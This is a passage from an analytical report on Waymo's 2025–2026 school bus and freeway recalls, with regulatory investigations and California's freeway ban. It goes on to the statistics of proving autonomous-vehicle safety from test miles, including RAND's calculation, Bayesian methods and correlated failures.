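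The five passes are weaker evidence against the repair than the letter suggests, because Waymo was still installing the hotfix until 17 November and some of the cars involved may not have had it yet. The passes do show that the assurance of 5 November was premature. Four days after the letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would suspend service during those hours, whether it had a software fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service, because it believed the fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

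By then, the district had recorded a pass that the staged installation could not explain. On 1 December, a Waymo car drove past a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January 2026. The district's count had reached 23 by then, according to Education Week (2026).

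NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the best documented of the later incidents, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises cars from a distance. The assistant answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

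The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer. But the events differ from those in the recall report, where the software moved a car on because the car seemed to be blocking a priority vehicle. In January, the car stopped and stayed until a human assistant told it that the signals were off. The November repair requires the software to remain stationary for a bus with active signals. If the software accepted the assistant's answer, it would have treated the signals as inactive, and the repaired rule would not have applied. This reading goes beyond what the NTSB has established, but if it is correct, the repair could have worked as designed without preventing the incident.

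### Several causes behind one visible failure

A camera on a bus records that a car went past but not why, and quite different errors look the same in the video.

| Possible cause | Effect of the new order of priority |
|---|---|
| The software concludes that the car is blocking a priority vehicle | Prevents the pass; this is the defect Waymo diagnosed |
| The software does not recognise the bus, or cannot make out its lights and stop arm | None |
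| A remote assistant reports that the signals are off | None, if the software relies on the answer |
| The software applies the wrong version of the local traffic law | None |

The first and third rows correspond to documented events, although the NTSB has not yet confirmed that the assistant's answer caused the January pass. The other two are possibilities that NHTSA raised with Waymo. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before the recall filing, NHTSA asked how Waymo's software detects and classifies stopped school buses, whether its behaviour varies by location, and what criteria the ADS or a remote assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed. Waymo's hotfix may also have reduced some of these errors, since it contained other improvements to behaviour around school buses, but the recall report does not specify those improvements.

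Some evidence suggests that the August release was not the only cause. Waymo told CBS News that the software issue had "contributed" to the incidents. Its engineers had investigated an increased rate of passes, which suggests that some cars were already passing buses at a lower rate. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* dates the district's count from the first week of classes in August, but Waymo did not deploy the release broadly until mid-September. If any of those passes happened in the first weeks of term, the release is unlikely to explain them. This evidence is not conclusive, because the article does not date each pass.

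Under Zhao and colleagues' definition of the failure rate, a repair that removes one group of failing scenarios lowers the rate by the probability of that group and leaves the other failures unchanged. If the diagnosed defect caused most of the passes, the repair should have reduced them sharply but not ended them. The remaining passes might then look like proof that the repair had failed, even though they had other causes.

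A successful test of the hotfix has the same limitation. Waymo reports that it validated the hotfix before deployment. If the validation replayed the autumn incidents and the cars now remained stopped, it showed that the diagnosed mechanism no longer operated in those cases. It could not show that a car would remain stopped when a remote assistant gave it false information, unless the test included such a case.

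### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened RQ26006, a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA uses recall queries to examine whether a remedy was adequate. Here it will also look for what caused the incidents after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the hotfix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), citing the filing, reports that the total is confidential. The query may lead to a new or wider recall, but opening it is not a finding that the repair failed.

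Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of recall procedures for driving software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

Most of the passes NHTSA counted could have come after the repair even if Waymo's silence since March reflects a real improvement, because neither gives a rate. The August release was in broad use for about two months before the repair was complete, and NHTSA opened the query almost a year after the repair, so even a much lower rate could produce more passes in the later period. The Austin figures suggest some decline. The district counted 19 passes in roughly 13 weeks up to 20 November and four more in the nine weeks up to 23 January. Even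 if schools were closed for three of those nine weeks, the later rate is about 0.7 a week, less than half the earlier one. But with only four passes, chance could matter, and the number of Waymo cars near Austin's buses may have changed.

NHTSA evidently knows of more incidents than these. At least 14 of the Austin passes happened before Waymo's assurance of 5 November. If the agency's count includes all of those, a majority after the repair would have to be at least 15 incidents, far more than the public Austin record shows up to January.

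Waymo's statement concerns citations, and a car can pass a bus without receiving one, as happened in the company's first known event. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run. The statement does not rule out citations between November and March, so if the passes did stop in the spring, the cause may be a later software update or a change in remote assistance, and not the hotfix alone.

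NHTSA has already requested data that would provide better evidence, including the number of times each car encountered a stopped school bus and the software version involved in each incident. Dividing passes by encounters, and comparing the results for the same cities before and after each update, would show whether the behaviour became rarer. To find out whether the diagnosed defect was gone, engineers would have to check the internal data from each later pass to see whether the software had again moved the car to clear the way for a priority vehicle. The hotfix could remove that defect while the overall rate of passes remained too high.

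### The comparison with human drivers

Human drivers also pass school buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles went past the same bus on East Oltorf Street, three of them after the Waymo car had stopped and before it sent a request for help. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly, but the recall report in NHTSA's files gives no figures. Without those figures and the number of school buses that Waymo's cars encountered, nobody outside the company can tell whether its cars handled school buses better or worse than human drivers.

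When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That figure bears on the overall risk to pedestrians but does not measure behaviour around school buses. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that no child had been struck in the Austin incidents. This is reassuring, but a few dozen passes without a collision are little evidence of how often such a pass would injure a child.

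The comparison must also account for how errors spread. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect, because they ran the same software. A bad release can produce the same mistake in every city where the fleet operates, while a careless driver endangers the children at the stops on one route. Shared software also lets a company correct the whole fleet within days, as Waymo did with the hotfix between 5 and 17 November, provided it has found the right cause.

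## The freeway and flood recalls of 2026: situations met after deployment

Waymo's school bus failures became visible after a software change, while its freeway failures came after it began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times. Waymo updated the software and returned to the freeways in late June. Its cars entered closed lanes 11 more times in the autumn, and California barred them from the state's freeways. Two other recalls in 2026, over flooded roads and police officers directing traffic, also concerned situations that the cars met in service and handled badly.

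### From the freeway launch to the June recall

Waymo's public freeway service began in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reports that no other company in the United States offered such rides to the public at the time. On 21 November 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enlarged the area where Waymo was permitted to operate. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, the area grew from the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and little more than the city of Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. The permit set only an outer limit, and Waymo announced no timetable for using the added territory. By November 2026, Waymo had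 added Miami and Austin and allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

Freeways have few pedestrians and little crossing traffic, but adding them to the ODD exposes the car to closed ramps, lanes closed off by cones, and work crews beside fast traffic. On a city street, a car that cannot interpret a scene can often stop and ask a remote assistant for help. Stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous, so the car has to resolve more of these situations while driving at high speed.

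According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its operation learned of closures and responded to them. The filing describes the Phoenix zones as "pre-planned", so Waymo could in principle have known about them before any car arrived.

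On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered freeway lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all of which had the fifth generation of Waymo's ADS and could drive on freeways without a human driver.

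The filing attributes the defect to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In Phoenix, according to the filing, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, some cars may have recognised the cones but treated another hazard as more important. The filing does not name that hazard, but it could have been a slow vehicle or an object in the car's lane. Wrong priorities had also caused the diagnosed school bus defect. Avoiding obstacles is normally the right priority on a freeway, but it becomes dangerous when the car avoids one by driving into an area where people are working.

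The software remedy addressed both errors by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be inside a zone. Waymo changed its operations to identify planned zones better and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered one. The company began updating the cars on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and finished the update on 29 June.

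### The autumn entries and California's ban

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the November filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. These entries are probably among the first eight incidents.

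On 6 November, Waymo released another software update, intended to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes marked as closed by cones. Either those cars had the update and it was not enough, or Waymo had left them on the freeway without protection it considered necessary.

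Also on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, by Potter, reports that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it. The June remedy had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing this applies only to cars that detect they may be in a construction zone, and a traffic break can happen where there is no construction.

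The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November after concluding that driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". It reached this conclusion because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite the company's earlier corrections. The restriction covers both passenger service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo suspended freeway rides in every other state as well. It continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

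Two days later, Waymo filed recall 26E086 for 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet. Unlike the June recall, this one included the sixth generation of the ADS. Waymo attributed the defect to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

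### Flooded lanes and officers' signals

On 20 April 2026, the day the Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix entries, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the general defect as a risk that, on faster roads, the car may slow but not stop for a flooded lane it may be unable to cross.

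The car's perception worked well enough in this case to detect a possible hazard, but the weakness was in its response, which was to slow down rather than stop. Slowing down suits shallow water, and a car that stopped for every large puddle would block traffic and might cause a rear-end collision. In deep water, however, a car that drives in slowly can still lose control, which the recall was meant to prevent. The filing leaves the cause field blank, so it isn't clear whether the car misjudged the depth or had no rule for stopping on such a road.

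The other recall filed on 19 November concerned police hand signals. A car could stop correctly for an officer's signal but then move off again, and might enter the junction without permission. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with software older than an update of 17 September, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report on NHTSA's notice. It followed a collision in which, Claims Journal reports, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Perhaps the software treated the instruction as over once it could no longer detect the officer. If so, the error resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded its earlier data on a pedestrian whenever her label changed.

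| Recall | Vehicles | Behaviour | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026, May | 3,791 | Slows but may not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | Limits by weather and place; final remedy in development at filing |
| 26E035, June | 3,871 | Enters freeway construction zones and drives through at speed | Software update, 16 to 29 June |
| 26E086, November | 4,488 | Enters closed freeway lanes and continues | No freeway driving; final remedy in development |
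| Manual traffic control, November | 4,488 | Stops for an officer but may not stay stopped | Software update, completed 6 November |

### Widening and narrowing the ODD

The link between a wider ODD and new failures is clearest for the freeway recalls. Before the launch, cars in the public service had not encountered closed ramps and coned-off lanes at freeway speed. The link is weaker for the other two, because officers direct traffic on ordinary city streets and roads with a 40 mph limit are hardly new to robotaxis. In those cases, the amount of driving may have mattered more, since a larger fleet encounters rare situations sooner even if its ODD stays the same.

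An ODD also changes without any decision by the company. A freeway that was open in the afternoon may have a closed ramp at night, and a dry road may flood within an hour. When Waymo added freeways to its ODD, it therefore had to make sure its cars could handle closures or avoid them. Avoiding them requires reliable information about where they are, from a road authority, a map or the car's own sensors.

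Narrowing the ODD was the fastest response in each case where Waymo used it. On the day of the flood event, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. After the Bay Area entries of 18 May, it restricted freeway driving within a day but did not begin the software update until four weeks later. Engineers can impose a restriction without knowing the cause of a failure, as long as they know roughly where it occurs.

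In Zhao and colleagues' formula for the failure rate, a software repair is meant to change I(x) from 1 to 0 for the dangerous scenarios. A restriction leaves I(x) unchanged and removes those scenarios from the range over which the formula adds up probabilities. The software can still handle closed lanes as badly as before, but the cars no longer encounter them. This works only as long as the restriction keeps the cars out of those scenarios. Keeping every car off freeways is simple to enforce, but a rule based on flood risk depends on the forecast and can miss flooding from a burst water main in dry weather.

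Lifting a restriction requires evidence that the software has improved. Waymo lifted its April restriction after taking measures against the kind of construction zone entry seen in Phoenix. In May, its cars entered construction zones in a different way, by driving between cones on the freeway itself. The measures may well have worked against missed ramp signs, but the cars could mishandle freeway closures in more than one way.

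### Several cars failing on the same day

Twelve of the 13 spring entries happened on just two days. Independent failures would hardly ever bunch together like this. If entries occurred independently at a constant average rate of λ per day, the probability of exactly k entries on a given day would follow the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The June filing lists 13 entries over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, an average of λ ≈ 0.34 per day. At that rate, the probability of seven or more entries on a particular day is about 8 in 100 million, and the probability of this happening on any of the 38 days is about 1 in 300,000. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of this period, so the cars had fewer days on which to fail. But even if all 13 entries had to fall within 19 days, the probability would rise only to about 1 in 7,000, so coincidence is not a reasonable explanation.

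A same-day cluster of errors needs a shared trigger as well as shared software. The whole fleet ran the defective school bus release, yet the known passes were spread over months because the cars met buses in different places. If one car mishandles a closure, the next car to arrive with the same software, the same map and a similar view of the cones is likely to mishandle it too. Human drivers also make correlated mistakes, for example at a badly signed junction, but they differ in attention and experience, and some of them will notice the signs.

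Clustered failures make a measured failure rate less certain. If events are independent, the usual estimate of a count's variance is the count itself, so 13 entries give a standard deviation of √13, or about 3.6. If the entries come in groups and only the groups are independent, the estimate is the sum of the squared group sizes. Treating each date as one group gives a variance of 1² + 5² + 7² = 75 and a standard deviation of about 8.7, which is 2.4 times as large. This figure is rough because there are only three groups and it is unclear from the filing whether the five Phoenix cars entered at the same place.

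The same problem affects periods without failures. A thousand cars driving safely past one well-marked closure are closer to one test repeated many times than to a thousand separate tests, and the whole fleet may fail to recognise the next closure because of its layout. The autumn incidents in the November filing begin on 1 October, more than three months after Waymo started returning to freeways. If no car entered a closed lane in between, the summer would have looked like better evidence for the repair than it was. Common formulas for inferring a maximum failure rate from failure-free miles assume independence, so they can set that maximum too low after such a period.

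The cars made 13 entries in 38 days during the spring and 11 in 40 days during the autumn. As with the school bus passes, rates cannot be calculated from these counts, because the number of closures the cars encountered in either period is not public. The counts therefore do not show that the June repair achieved almost nothing. At least three of the autumn entries also fell on a single day, and probably six fell on two days, so the later count is as uncertain as the earlier one.

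Clustering also affects severity. Seven cars entering a construction zone one after another endanger the same crew seven times. If the entries were spread over a year, the company would have a chance to intervene after each of the first six.

### Good monitoring or inadequate testing

Waymo presented the spring events as a problem it had found and dealt with. According to SelfDrivingCars360's *Waymo restricts freeway rides after robotaxis enter work zones*, the company said it had identified "an area of improvement", voluntarily limited freeway driving and notified regulators. The dates support much of this, since Waymo restricted operations within a day of the main clusters and on the same day as the flood event. The June filing mentions no collision or injury, and Waymo reported none in the closed-lane events behind the November recall. Waymo also had the authority and technical means to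 take a whole fleet off the freeways at once, which no regulator could do with human drivers.

Still, a committee that meets the next morning cannot prevent a cluster of incidents. By the time Waymo restricted freeway driving in May, all seven cars had entered the closed lanes. To stop the later ones, the company would have had to detect the first entry within minutes and divert every car heading for the same closure. No one was injured, but that was partly luck, since it depended on where the workers and their vehicles happened to be. One passenger thought they would die, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. In the case of the hidden police officer, monitoring did not find the problem before a collision, and the recall came afterward.

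Critics can reply that these situations are ordinary. Road authorities close lanes every week, roads flood, and police officers direct traffic when signals fail. Any list of functional scenarios for a freeway would include "lane closed for construction", but that phrase covers a vast number of concrete scenarios, which differ in cone spacing, signs, lighting and surrounding traffic. The Bay Area entries may have required a particular combination of cones and another hazard. Waymo could have tested hundreds of closures before November 2025 without encountering that combination, and the recall filings do not describe what it tested.

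Minimum test distances offer little protection against this kind of gap. In April 2026, California approved regulations that require developers of light vehicles to complete 50,000 test miles in each phase before deployment (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Waymo's fleet would cover that distance in about four hours at the two million miles a week that NHTSA attributed to it in 2025, and might not pass a single closed ramp in that time.

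The spring entries are therefore compatible with both views. Pre-release testing missed something that engineers could have foreseen in general terms, and monitoring then found it quickly. The autumn entries are harder to excuse. By June, Waymo knew that closed freeway lanes were hazardous, so the scenario had moved from area 3 to area 2 in the terms of ISO 21448. Waymo had found causes, changed the software and judged the result good enough to put driverless cars back on freeways. Eleven further entries suggest that its validation covered too few kinds of closure, even if the update prevented many other entries.

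The DMV will not lift its ban on Waymo's freeway driving until the company shows that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Potter reports that the agency has given no date for a decision.

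## How many miles would prove safety: the RAND calculation and its successors

The 50,000 test miles California requires per phase provide almost no evidence about the death rate, because human drivers in the United States cover about 90 million miles for every person killed. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and often billions, before their record on deaths became statistically convincing. Later researchers have tried to reduce that distance by adding evidence from outside the road test, and have examined what happens when the study's assumptions fail.

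The benchmark is human driving in 2013, when crashes killed 32,719 people and injured a reported 2.3 million over nearly 3 trillion miles. That is 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

### A test without failures

Let F be the probability that a car fails in any one mile, where a failure is whatever event the tester has chosen, such as a death. The probability of a mile without failure is 1 − F. If F is the same for every mile and the miles are independent, the probability of driving n miles without failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. The tester wants this to be small for a car that is not good enough, so that luck is a poor explanation for a clean record. If C is the confidence level, the required distance satisfies

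(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

For the US fatality rate, F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. With C = 0.95,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

When F is this small, ln(1 − F) is almost equal to −F, so the required distance is about three times the average distance between failures. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. The required distance also depends on the confidence level, falling to about 64 million miles at 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, and rising to about 420 million at 99%.

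Betschinske and colleagues show that ISO 21448 contains the same calculation in different symbols. The standard's test distance is −ln(α) / A, where α is 1 − C and A is the highest acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour. At 95% confidence, a braking system that is allowed to brake without cause once in a distance B must drive about 3B without doing so.

If a failure occurs, the tester cannot simply extend the test, because, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, doing so raises the chance of passing a bad system above the nominal level. Suppose a company plans to drive 275 million miles without a death, but one occurs. A test that allowed one death from the start would need about 435 million miles, so the company drives another 160 million and declares success if nobody else dies. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass the original test 5% of the time, but would pass about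 7.6% of the time if the company could extend the test in this way.

### What "95% confidence" means

In this result, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. Kalra and Paddock warn in a note against reading it as a 95% probability that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. That probability also depends on how likely the cars were to be safe before the test.

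Suppose companies develop 1,000 designs, of which 900 are exactly as dangerous as human drivers and 100 are so safe that they practically always pass. If every design is tested at 95% confidence, about 45 of the 900 will pass by luck, along with the 100 safe ones. Nearly a third of the designs that pass will then be no safer than a human driver. That share would be far smaller if most of the 1,000 designs were safe.

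### Allowing for crashes

The failure-free calculation gives a minimum, since real fleets crash. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a failure rate to within 20%. If testers count x failures, the standard deviation of the count is about √x, so the relative error at 95% confidence is 1.96 / √x. Setting this to 0.2 gives x = 96. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles.

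They also asked how many miles would show that a fleet is better than human drivers if its true rate is 20% lower. Let H be the human rate and A the fleet's rate. Then

n = A × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − A))²

The number 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of declaring an equally dangerous fleet better. The number 0.842 gives a fleet that really is 20% better an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call the power of the test. For deaths, the result is 11 billion miles. Dropping the power requirement lowers this to 5 billion, but a fleet that really is 20% better would then pass only half the time. Because the difference H − A is squared, the required mileage rises steeply as the improvement gets smaller, and a fleet with 5% fewer deaths would need 215 billion miles.

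| Miles needed to show, at 95% confidence, | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| that the rate is no higher than for humans, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| what the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that a fleet 20% better than humans is better, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

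Even these figures treat the human rate as exactly known, but one study that Kalra and Paddock cite suggests that police records may miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. The human death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. Allowing for this uncertainty would increase the distances, but a regulator willing to accept cars slightly worse than human drivers could use a weaker test that needs fewer miles.

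Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended simulation and scenario tests, pilot schemes, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. When they wrote, Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. In 2025, NHTSA reported that Waymo was driving two million miles a week. At that pace, a fleet covers 275 million miles in under three years but needs more than a century to cover 11 billion. Waymo had reached 271 million by mid-2026. More importantly, a company accumulates such distances by carrying the public, so they come too late to justify the original decision to release.

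### Ultra-high reliability

Researchers had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software more than twenty years earlier. A common requirement in civil aviation was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this target reasonable because, even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. But they argued that nobody could demonstrate that complex software met the target.

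Their main example is a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure, judged by an observer who had no opinion about its reliability before the test. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. The same odds for a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free observation, or about 114,000 years. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must essentially believe before the test begins that the system will run that long without failure.

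Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA in the same year. They called a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

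Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, the reliability growth model, which uses the improvement from past repairs to predict the failure rate after the latest one. They fitted such a model to six experimental programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

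Matching the human fatality rate is a somewhat easier target than Butler and Finelli's ultrareliable range. At RAND's average of 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just outside that range. Thousands of cars can also run the same software and pool their miles, which makes 275 million miles achievable for a large fleet. Proving that cars are 100 times safer than human drivers would put the target well inside the range and require 27.5 billion miles without a death.

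Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They reject the view of some later authors that the 1993 work set a fixed limit. By 2011, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubt then shifted to whether the test equipment could be trusted and could recognise a wrong output.

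### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference includes what a developer knows before the road test, all of which the classical calculation ignores. The assessor starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each possible failure rate is, and updates it with the test results to obtain a posterior. The posterior gives the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, which is what many people wrongly think 95% confidence means.

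Choosing the prior is difficult because few assessors can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. A prior chosen for mathematical convenience adds beliefs that nobody has justified, and those beliefs can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε", where ε is the developer's engineering target. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the safety claim.

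For a test without failures, the least favourable prior has only two points. Let q be the assessor's confidence in the target ε, and p the less demanding limit that the test is supposed to prove. The probability q must lie somewhere at or below ε. Of all these rates, ε itself makes a clean record least likely, so a pessimist puts the whole of q there. The remaining 1 − q must lie above ε. Placing it between ε and p would support the claim, so the pessimist moves it just above p, the unacceptable rate at which a clean record is most likely. The posterior confidence is then

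q(1 − ε)ⁿ / [q(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to RAND's question, setting p to the human fatality rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and ε a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the system's rate is no higher than ε needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is no higher than p. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

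The difference is easier to see in odds, where a 95% probability is 19 to 1. The 90% assessor starts at 9 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 2.1. The 10% assessor starts at 1 to 9, so the test has to multiply the odds by 171. RAND's 275 million miles multiply the odds by about 19, enough to take someone from 50% to 95%.

The saving of about 200 million miles therefore comes entirely from a very strong prior belief, 90% confidence that an untested car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods and that is sufficient to avoid accidents. Such a subsystem may be hard to build for city traffic because, although stopping the car is simple, recognising that it needs to stop may require the same learned perception that the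 subsystem is supposed to guard against. Waymo's separate checking layer, for example, also uses AI.

An assessor who has justified confidence only in ε cannot use this method to claim a rate lower than ε, however many miles the cars drive.

With the same 90% belief, one death also raises the total distance that the formula requires from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. Under the least favourable prior in this case, a car that meets the target is almost perfect, with a rate as low as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, the lowest that the assessor thinks possible. A death is nearly impossible for such a car, so it is strong evidence that the car missed the target. The company could object that no real car is that close to perfect, but it would then have to justify a higher minimum rate, which would reduce the distance.

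### Falling disengagement rates

A disengagement occurs when a test car hands control to its safety driver or the driver takes over. Disengagements are far more frequent than serious crashes, and companies must report them when testing on public roads, so their decline looks like a quick measure of progress. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the conference version of the 2020 paper, applies reliability growth models to real disengagement data. Zhao and colleagues found the models useful for planning road tests but rejected them as evidence that a car is safe enough.

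The disengagement rate depends on the driver as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over when there is no danger, and an inattentive one misses a dangerous situation that happens to end well. As the car improves, drivers are likely to trust it more and watch it less closely, so disengagements can fall faster than the danger does. In Tempe, the operator started steering only 0.02 seconds before the impact. A company judged by this rate also has a reason to reduce disengagements without making its cars safer.

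Zhao and colleagues also object that, even with perfect data, a downward trend over many versions does not mean that every update is an improvement. The model predicts the newest version's failure rate from older versions, so its prediction can't reflect a change for the worse until failures occur. Such a trend would miss an update like Waymo's August 2025 release, which introduced the school bus regression. Littlewood and Strigini had written in 1993 that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do.

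Zhao and colleagues allow trends as a source of prior belief. Analysts would first have to remove unnecessary takeovers from the data and add the dangerous situations that nobody noticed. They would also need to check that predictions the model makes with 99% confidence are right about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely tested.

### Miles that are not independent

The failure-free formula multiplies the same probability once for every mile, which is valid only if one mile's outcome does not affect the next. Real failures can be far from independent, as in the freeway entries of 2026, when as many as seven cars failed on one day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows the assessor to doubt independence. Its model includes both the probability of failure and the probability that a failure is directly followed by another.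 If the two are equal, outcomes are independent, and if the second is larger, failures cluster. The assessor states how strongly they suspect clustering, and the method again looks for the least favourable prior.

As the cars drive on without failure, the assessor's guaranteed confidence first rises but eventually falls towards zero, even if the initial suspicion was small. A car that fails only once in ten billion miles still becomes more likely to have failed at some point as the distance grows. In the rival explanation, the car is not safe enough, but its outcomes are so strongly linked that a run that begins well continues well. The probability of a clean record then stays almost constant as the distance grows, so an extremely long clean record fits the rival explanation better. Outcomes could be linked this way in practice if the test routes contain only easy situations or the recording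 equipment misses failures.

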